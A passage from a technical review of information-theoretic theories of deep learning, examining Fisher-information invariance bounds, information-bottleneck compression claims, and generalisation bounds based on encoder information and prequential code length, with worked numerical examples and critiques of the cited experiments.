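Achille and colleagues instead give (1/β) Dᵀ JFJᵀ D, which replaces the inverse of JF⁻¹Jᵀ with JFJᵀ. The two matrices are not equal in general. The table shows two cases with one output and two weights, where F is diagonal with entries 1 and 100.

| J | Exact value, 1/(JF⁻¹Jᵀ) | Printed value, JFJᵀ | Corrected limit, JFJᵀ/(JJᵀ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 101 | 25 |
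| (0.1, 0.1) | 99 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

The printed value is a hundred times too large in the first case and a hundred times too small in the second, so it isn't a bound in either direction. The last column repairs the step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (JJᵀ)² ≤ (JFJᵀ)(JF⁻¹Jᵀ), and rearranging gives

1/(JF⁻¹Jᵀ) ≤ JFJᵀ/(JJᵀ)².

For several outputs, the Gauss–Markov theorem gives the corresponding matrix inequality if the rows of J are independent. If F shrinks while J and D stay the same, the limit shrinks in proportion, so the paper's qualitative claim still holds.

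The condition on J matters because of the rescaling problem described earlier. Rescaling a weight can reduce J tenfold and F a hundredfold, which leaves JF⁻¹Jᵀ unchanged. The Fisher information of the weights falls, but the effective information stays the same. Comparing F between two networks is therefore informative about their activations only if their weights have comparable scales.

Achille and colleagues then convert Fisher information into mutual information with an approximation that contains the log determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This approximation assumes that the activations nearly determine the input, which is the opposite of the case the theory is about. It also fails for a layer with fewer units than the input has components, because the determinant is then zero and the formula gives minus infinity for mutual information, which can't be negative. The result is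 safest to read as a local claim that, with J and D held fixed, a flatter minimum makes small changes in the input harder to detect from the perturbed activations.

Effective invariance is also weaker than I(Z;V) = 0, because the activations still contain the unused information. A new classifier trained on the same activations could use the information about the squares. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that you can't tell from predictions alone what a representation leaves out, since adding an unused coordinate changes the representation but not the predictor.

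### The test with occluded digits

The 2019 experiments measured Fisher information but not nuisances. The direct test is in the 2018 paper, where Achille and Soatto trained a convolutional classifier on the digits covered by random squares, using the weight bottleneck at several values of β. They took Z to be the activations of the last convolutional layer before classification, which are 7 × 7 × 192 = 9,408 numbers per image.

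To estimate I(Z;V), they trained a second network, called a discriminator, for each value of β. Given a set of activations and an arrangement of squares, it estimated the probability D that the activations came from an arbitrary image rather than one with that arrangement. Then log[(1 − D)/D] estimates how much more likely the activations are under that arrangement than in general, and its average over matching pairs estimates I(Z;V). A matching pair with D = 0.2 contributes 1.39 nats. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two cases, D is 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.

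As the theory predicts, the estimate of I(Z;V) fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate stayed below the theoretical limit and followed a similar trend.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The paper states that the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. A lower value may mean that the discriminator could no longer read the arrangement, even though the information was still there. To register all 49 nats of an arrangement, the discriminator would have to output probabilities of about 5 × 10⁻²². The training noise was Gaussian instead of log-normal, which should make little difference according to the paper, and the first and last layers had no noise.

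The theorem also can't explain the result by itself. Z has 9,408 numbers and every noisy layer is at least that wide, so the formula for several layers allows at least 9,408 nats, about 190 times what the arrangement contains. The network therefore discarded much more than the formula required. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary noiseless network with low weight information would be invariant, because this network had noise built in, and training a noisy classifier to keep the digit is a direct way to make it drop everything else.

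In a second demonstration, Achille and Soatto trained a classifier to recognise 40 yes/no attributes in photographs of faces, then trained a generator to reconstruct each photograph from the classifier's activations. With a small β, the reconstructions resembled the originals, including the background. With a larger β, they kept the hair colour, sex and expression but had different backgrounds and hairstyles. This test covers nuisances that no one could list in advance, but it relies on judging the images by eye, and a generator can fail to reproduce details that the activations contain.

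### Later tests on larger networks

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, tested invariance in networks without injected noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to tell only whether a photograph's class number was even or odd, which takes one bit. The photograph's class within its group of five is independent of that answer, so it is a nuisance of 2.32 bits.

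They estimated the information in the last layer by training a small network to predict the class from the activations and measuring its loss on new images. This estimate, which they call usable information, is a lower bound on the mutual information. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, the last layer first gained information about the exact class, then lost it after about 100 passes through the data, until only the one bit was left.

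This happened only with some training settings. The network kept the extra information when trained with batches of 256 or more, or with a learning rate of 0.01. This fits the earlier account that small batches and high learning rates act like a high temperature and favour flat minima, but Kleinman and colleagues didn't measure the information in the weights in these runs. The activations may also have held information that their reading network couldn't decode. The network trained at a rate of 0.01 still reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% and 96.8% at higher rates, so a network can do nearly as well without becoming invariant.

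The starting weights also affect what the activations carry. In a simpler task, small networks had to identify the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard and then report whether the target of that colour was on the left or the right. The targets swapped sides at random, so the colour was independent of the correct answer. Networks that started from random weights ended with almost no usable information about the colour in their last layer. Networks that first spent 20 passes learning to report the colour still carried it after 80 passes on the real task, and those pretrained for longer kept more of it. Training moved these networks towards invariance but stopped at a nearby solution that reused what they had already learned.

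Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, avoid mutual information altogether. They measure how much a network's output can change per unit of small change in the input, averaged over inputs, and call this the maximum local sensitivity. Their argument uses the same fact as the 2018 theorem, that the first layer's weights multiply the input. The output's derivative with respect to those weights is therefore proportional to the length of the input, and its derivative with respect to the input contains the weights. For a network that fits its training data exactly under a squared loss, this gives

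sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ √(average of 1/‖x‖²) √S,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch an input, and S is the total curvature of the loss. Reducing the curvature to a quarter halves the limit if the first layer's weights stay the same size. No noise is involved, so the result applies directly to ordinary networks.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both the curvature and the sensitivity of a VGG-11 network. Chen and colleagues also compared 181 pretrained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Flatter networks tended to be less sensitive, but two families of models were exceptions, and the trend appeared only after correcting curvature and sensitivity for scale. This is the largest test of the link from flat minima to activations. However, sensitivity here measures the response to small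 input changes in any direction, while adding ten squares to a digit is a large change in particular places. A network could have low sensitivity and still record where the squares are.

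## Whether compressed activations explain generalisation

In the argument so far, compressed activations matter only for invariance. Another theory, also called the information bottleneck, uses them to explain generalisation as well. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) distinguishes this activation theory, in which the input is compressed and the quantity is I(Z;X), from the weight theory, in which the model is compressed and the quantity is I(W;S). A network can have a low value of one quantity and a high value of the other.

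### Fitting, then compressing

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) began the activation theory of deep networks with *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. By the data processing inequality, information about the input X and the label Y cannot increase from layer to layer. They proposed plotting each layer Z on an "information plane", with I(Z;X) on one axis and I(Z;Y) on the other. The solutions of the activation bottleneck form a curve on this plane, and a good network's layers should lie close to it.

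Their case for generalisation rests on an earlier bound for representations with K possible values. The error in estimating I(Z;Y) from n examples is at most of order K|𝒴|/√n, where |𝒴| is the number of classes. They replaced K with 2^I(Z;X), measured in bits, and concluded that hidden layers must compress the input to generalise. The bound is informative only when K is small. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, it exceeds all 2.30 nats in the label once K passes about 51, which is 5.7 bits and only 2.4 bits more than the label itself.

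Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression during training. Each input consisted of 12 yes/no values, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and the input almost determined the yes/no label. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate the information in a layer, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

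Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of later passes, they lost information about the input, although training did not penalise that information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases, and believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

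They attributed compression to the noise in SGD. After about 350 passes through the training data, the gradient's variation between batches exceeded its average, so the weights moved almost at random. Random movement spreads the weights as widely as a low training error permits, and they argued that this also maximises the uncertainty about the input given the activations.

Compression did harm in one of their own experiments. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase removed much of the layers' information about the label. With 85%, that information mostly kept rising.

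### What the bins measured

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the two phases in tanh networks. When they replaced tanh with ReLU units, the layers gained information about the input throughout training. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST digits, where they estimated the information by a different method.

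Suppose a single tanh unit receives a Gaussian input X with standard deviation 1 and outputs tanh(wX). With 30 bins, the binned output holds about 1.8 nats of information about X when w = 0.1 and 3.4 when w = 1. It holds only 1.4 when w = 10, because most outputs are then close to −1 or 1 and fall in the two end bins. As w grows further, the information approaches 0.69 nats, the same as a fair coin toss. Training usually enlarges the weights, so the binned information rises and then falls. Neither the output of a ReLU unit nor its binned information has an upper limit.

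Saxe and colleagues also found every combination of compression and generalisation:

| Network | Compressed the input? | Generalised well? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, original experiment | yes | yes |
| tanh, trained on 30% of the data | yes | no |
| ReLU, original experiment | no | yes |
| Linear, as many training examples as inputs | no | no |

Gradient descent on the whole training set, which has no randomness in its updates, compressed tanh networks about as much as SGD did, so the noise in SGD wasn't needed for compression. Saxe and colleagues also object to the theoretical argument. The spread of the weights describes how the results of different training runs vary, so a large spread doesn't imply that any particular trained network discards information about its input.

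A network can lose irrelevant information even when its total information about the input doesn't fall. In a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, information about the irrelevant inputs, I(Z;V), rose briefly and then fell, while total information about the input, I(Z;X), did not fall. The fall in I(Z;V) happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase. I(Z;X) therefore sets an upper limit on I(Z;V) but doesn't determine it.

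Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* why the bins matter so much. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs produce different activations for almost all weights, even in a narrow layer. The true I(Z;X) is therefore infinite for continuous inputs. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is log 4,096 = 8.3 nats in every layer throughout training. When they made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out at this value.

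To get a quantity that can change, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during both training and use. On MNIST, this hardly affected accuracy if the noise was small. A network without noise misclassified 50 validation digits on average, compared with 51 for noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 2,200 for 0.5. (The effective information in the previous section adds noise only in the analysis.)

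In these noisy networks, I(Z;X) fell when the activations for inputs of the same class clustered. Suppose a unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If the noise leaves all four outputs distinguishable, the unit carries log 4 = 1.39 nats about the input. If the three outputs of the first class merge, it carries 0.56 nats. Clustering also occurs in networks without noise, and binning measures it, so the earlier experiments had detected clustering rather than a change in mutual information.

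Clustering didn't reliably improve generalisation either. In Goldfeld and colleagues' version of the original experiment, the test loss rose from about training pass 3,200 while two layers were compressing. When they kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular and equal in length, compression almost disappeared, the test loss did not rise, and accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

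Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond by changing the quantity. They use synergy, the information that several features provide only in combination, as in the earlier example of whether two coin tosses match. For N features, their measure is

I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X without feature i;Y) + I(feature i;Y)].

Compression phases appeared for five activation functions, including ReLU, when complexity was measured with a term based on synergy, but only for tanh with the standard measure. Information was still estimated with bins, because other methods are too slow to run throughout training.

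Their evidence on generalisation comes from a separate experiment with ResNets of eight depths on CIFAR-10. It measured how much of a network's prediction depends on the combination of the image and its random augmentation. This share correlated with the generalisation gap at −0.79. The experiment varied only depth, so anything else that changes with depth could explain the correlation. It also measured a different quantity from the one that showed compression phases.

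In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used linear decoders instead of estimating mutual information. For each layer of nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, they measured how much of the variance in the layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last.

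The shape of the layer explained much of the loss of detail. Recoverability was lower where a layer had few outputs relative to the number of directions in which its input varied, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. Trained weights preserved more of the input than random weights in a layer of the same shape in some architectures, and less in others. So large classifiers discard detail, but training doesn't consistently make them discard more. The study covers fully trained networks and doesn't relate recoverability to the generalisation gap.

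### A compressed encoder that memorises its labels

Better measurements would not rescue the activation theory from a flaw in its argument about generalisation. The argument imagines that the encoder, meaning the layers that compute Z, is fixed before training. If Z has K possible values and labels are yes or no, only 2^K classifiers can be built on Z, and a large training set rules out a lucky fit by any of them. Replacing K with 2^I(Z;X) gives a conjecture that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

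gap ≤ √([2^I(Z;X) + log(2/δ)]/(2n)),

with I(Z;X) in bits. Removing one bit from a long representation would then be worth as much as doubling the training set.

Even for a fixed encoder, information is a poor substitute for the number of values Z can take. Suppose Z takes one value 99% of the time and is otherwise spread evenly over 2^92 rare values. Its entropy is about one bit. But no feasible training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the rare values, so if their labels are random, no learner can get its error much below 0.5%. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to keep the generalisation gap below ε, where H is the entropy of Z in bits, and that the exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable.

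The larger problem is that training also determines the encoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that low entropy then guarantees nothing about generalisation, because an encoder can memorise the training labels and still look compressed. Take 50,000 images with random yes/no labels, and an encoder that outputs the stored label for each training image and "no" for every other image. A new image almost never matches a stored one, so Z is nearly constant and I(Z;X) is practically zero. With δ = 0.05, the conjecture limits the gap to 0.007, but the actual gap is 0.5 because the training error is zero and the test error is 50%.

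The weight theory gives the right result in this case. When the weights store 50,000 yes/no labels, Xu and Raginsky's theorem guarantees only that the generalisation gap is at most 0.59, as calculated earlier.

### Adding the information in the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by combining the two theories. Let φ be the encoder up to some layer. Without constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

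gap ≤ √([I(Z;X|Y) + I(φ;S)]/n).

The first term is the information in the activations about a new input beyond its label. The second is the information in the encoder about the training set, which is zero if the encoder was fixed in advance, for instance by training it on other data. In that case the bound proves a stronger version of the conjecture, because it grows with the square root of the information instead of exponentially.

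The bound holds for all layers at once, so the best layer determines the result. These invented values, in nats, are for n = 50,000:

| Where Z is measured | I(Z;X∣Y) | I(φ;S) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 40,000 | 0 | 0.89 |
| A middle layer | 500 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| The last hidden layer | 20 | 4,000 | 0.28 |

For the output layer, the bound contains only the term for information the weights store about the training set, as Xu and Raginsky's does. The activation term, I(Z;X|Y), is therefore useful only if some hidden layer discards much of the input while its weights and those before it store little about the training set. In a noiseless tanh network with exact arithmetic, no layer discards anything, so I(Z;X|Y) is the same in every hidden layer as at the input, and hidden layers can't improve the bound. ReLU units, pooling, rounding or noise can reduce I(Z;X|Y).

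Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one. They tested their quantities on 540 ResNets trained on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. They combined three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes, and trained 20 networks for each of the 27 combinations, using different subsets and random seeds. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the correlations between these quantities and the gap in loss. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well the quantity ranks the networks by their gap.

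| Estimated quantity | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z;X), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(Z;X∣Y), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| I(W;S), whole network | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| I(Z;X∣Y) + I(φ;S), smallest over layers | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The sum has the strongest linear relation with the generalisation gap, but ranking the networks by average activation information, without the encoder term, works just as well. The estimates of activation information probably measure clustering, because they smooth the activations, which amounts to adding noise. The estimate of I(W;S) relies on a Gaussian fitted to the weights, and the estimate's weak correlation with the gap may reflect a poor fit.

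In 2023 and 2025, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski instead based their bounds on the description length of the representations rather than the weights. According to Yang and colleagues, they define this length as the average KL divergence between the distribution of Z and a symmetric prior, which must treat training and unseen examples with the same label alike. This rules out the memorising encoder above, which outputs "yes" for training images labelled "yes" and "no" for unseen images with that label. A symmetric prior can't predict which is which, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats per training example, although Z looks compressed.

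### Code length during training

Yang and colleagues connect the encoder term to the weights. If the weights have finite precision, then

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(W) ≤ expected length of a code for the weights.

The encoder's information about the data is at most the encoder's entropy. Because the weights determine the encoder, its entropy is at most that of the weights, which is at most the average length of any code for them. Weights with a short code therefore keep the encoder term small. A long code doesn't imply a large encoder term, and the code length doesn't constrain the activation term.

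They estimate the complexity of a network from its training run, using the prequential codes described earlier. The receiver already has the inputs, so the sender transmits only the labels. The prequential regret is the length of this code minus the final model's total loss on the same labels. For example, suppose the sender transmits 1,000 labels from ten classes. An untrained model codes the first 100 at 2.30 nats each, a partly trained one codes the next 300 at 1 nat each, and a better one codes the last 600 at 0.5 nats each. The total is 830 nats. If the final model's total loss is 10 nats, the regret is 820 nats, or 0.82 per label.

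Yang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least

I(W;Yⁿ|Xⁿ) + KL(true label distribution‖prequential predictions).

The first term is the information the weights hold about the labels, which Harutyunyan and colleagues try to keep low. The condition is that the final network gives the training labels a probability at least as high as their probability given its weights, taking into account all the label sets that could have led to those weights. Nobody can check this for a deep network. Yang and colleagues expect it to fail if the network underfits or memorises heavily.

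We can learn little about the weights from the theorem when the images determine the labels, as clear photographs nearly do. Knowing the images then leaves no uncertainty about the labels, so I(W;Yⁿ|Xⁿ) is zero. The regret comes entirely from the second term, the loss from predicting labels before learning the rule.

They also derive a bound on test error for a pool of examples split at random into n for training and t for testing. This bound is always vacuous. Its code has to specify the split, so the bound excludes only outcomes less likely than one particular split, which has probability 1/C(n+t, t), where C(n+t, t) is the number of possible splits. If a network gets exactly t examples in the pool wrong, a random split puts all of them in the test set with this same probability. The bound therefore can't exclude a network with no training errors and a test error of 100%, however small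 the regret. It can't exclude a test error of 100% for a network with training errors either, because they make that outcome more likely under a random split.

The case for the regret is therefore empirical. Yang and colleagues repeated the 540 CIFAR-10 runs of Kawaguchi and colleagues, adding the data in up to 40 blocks of increasing size and continuing from the previous weights each time. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error.

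They also trained 99 ResNets on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, varying the depth, the weight decay or the dropout rate while holding the other two fixed. The correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. Three networks had a negative regret, which can't limit any code length. Excessive weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%.

These correlations show that someone can rank similar networks by their gap without a separate test set, provided the networks are trained in stages. They don't show that a short description of the weights makes a network generalise, because the regret and the gap are similar by construction. The model that codes a block has not yet trained on it, so each block serves as a small test set. The regret per example is the average loss on new examples during training minus the final training loss, and the gap in loss is the same except that it uses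 the loss on new examples after training. Models trained on more than 40% of the data code half of the labels, so their losses should resemble the final test loss.

The 540 runs cover only 27 combinations of settings and the 99 runs only 33, so the evidence is also weaker than the number of networks suggests. A more informative test would compare how well the regret and the loss on the last block alone predict the gap, but the published comparison doesn't include this baseline. If the last block's loss predicted the gap equally well, the code length would add nothing to an ordinary held-out estimate.
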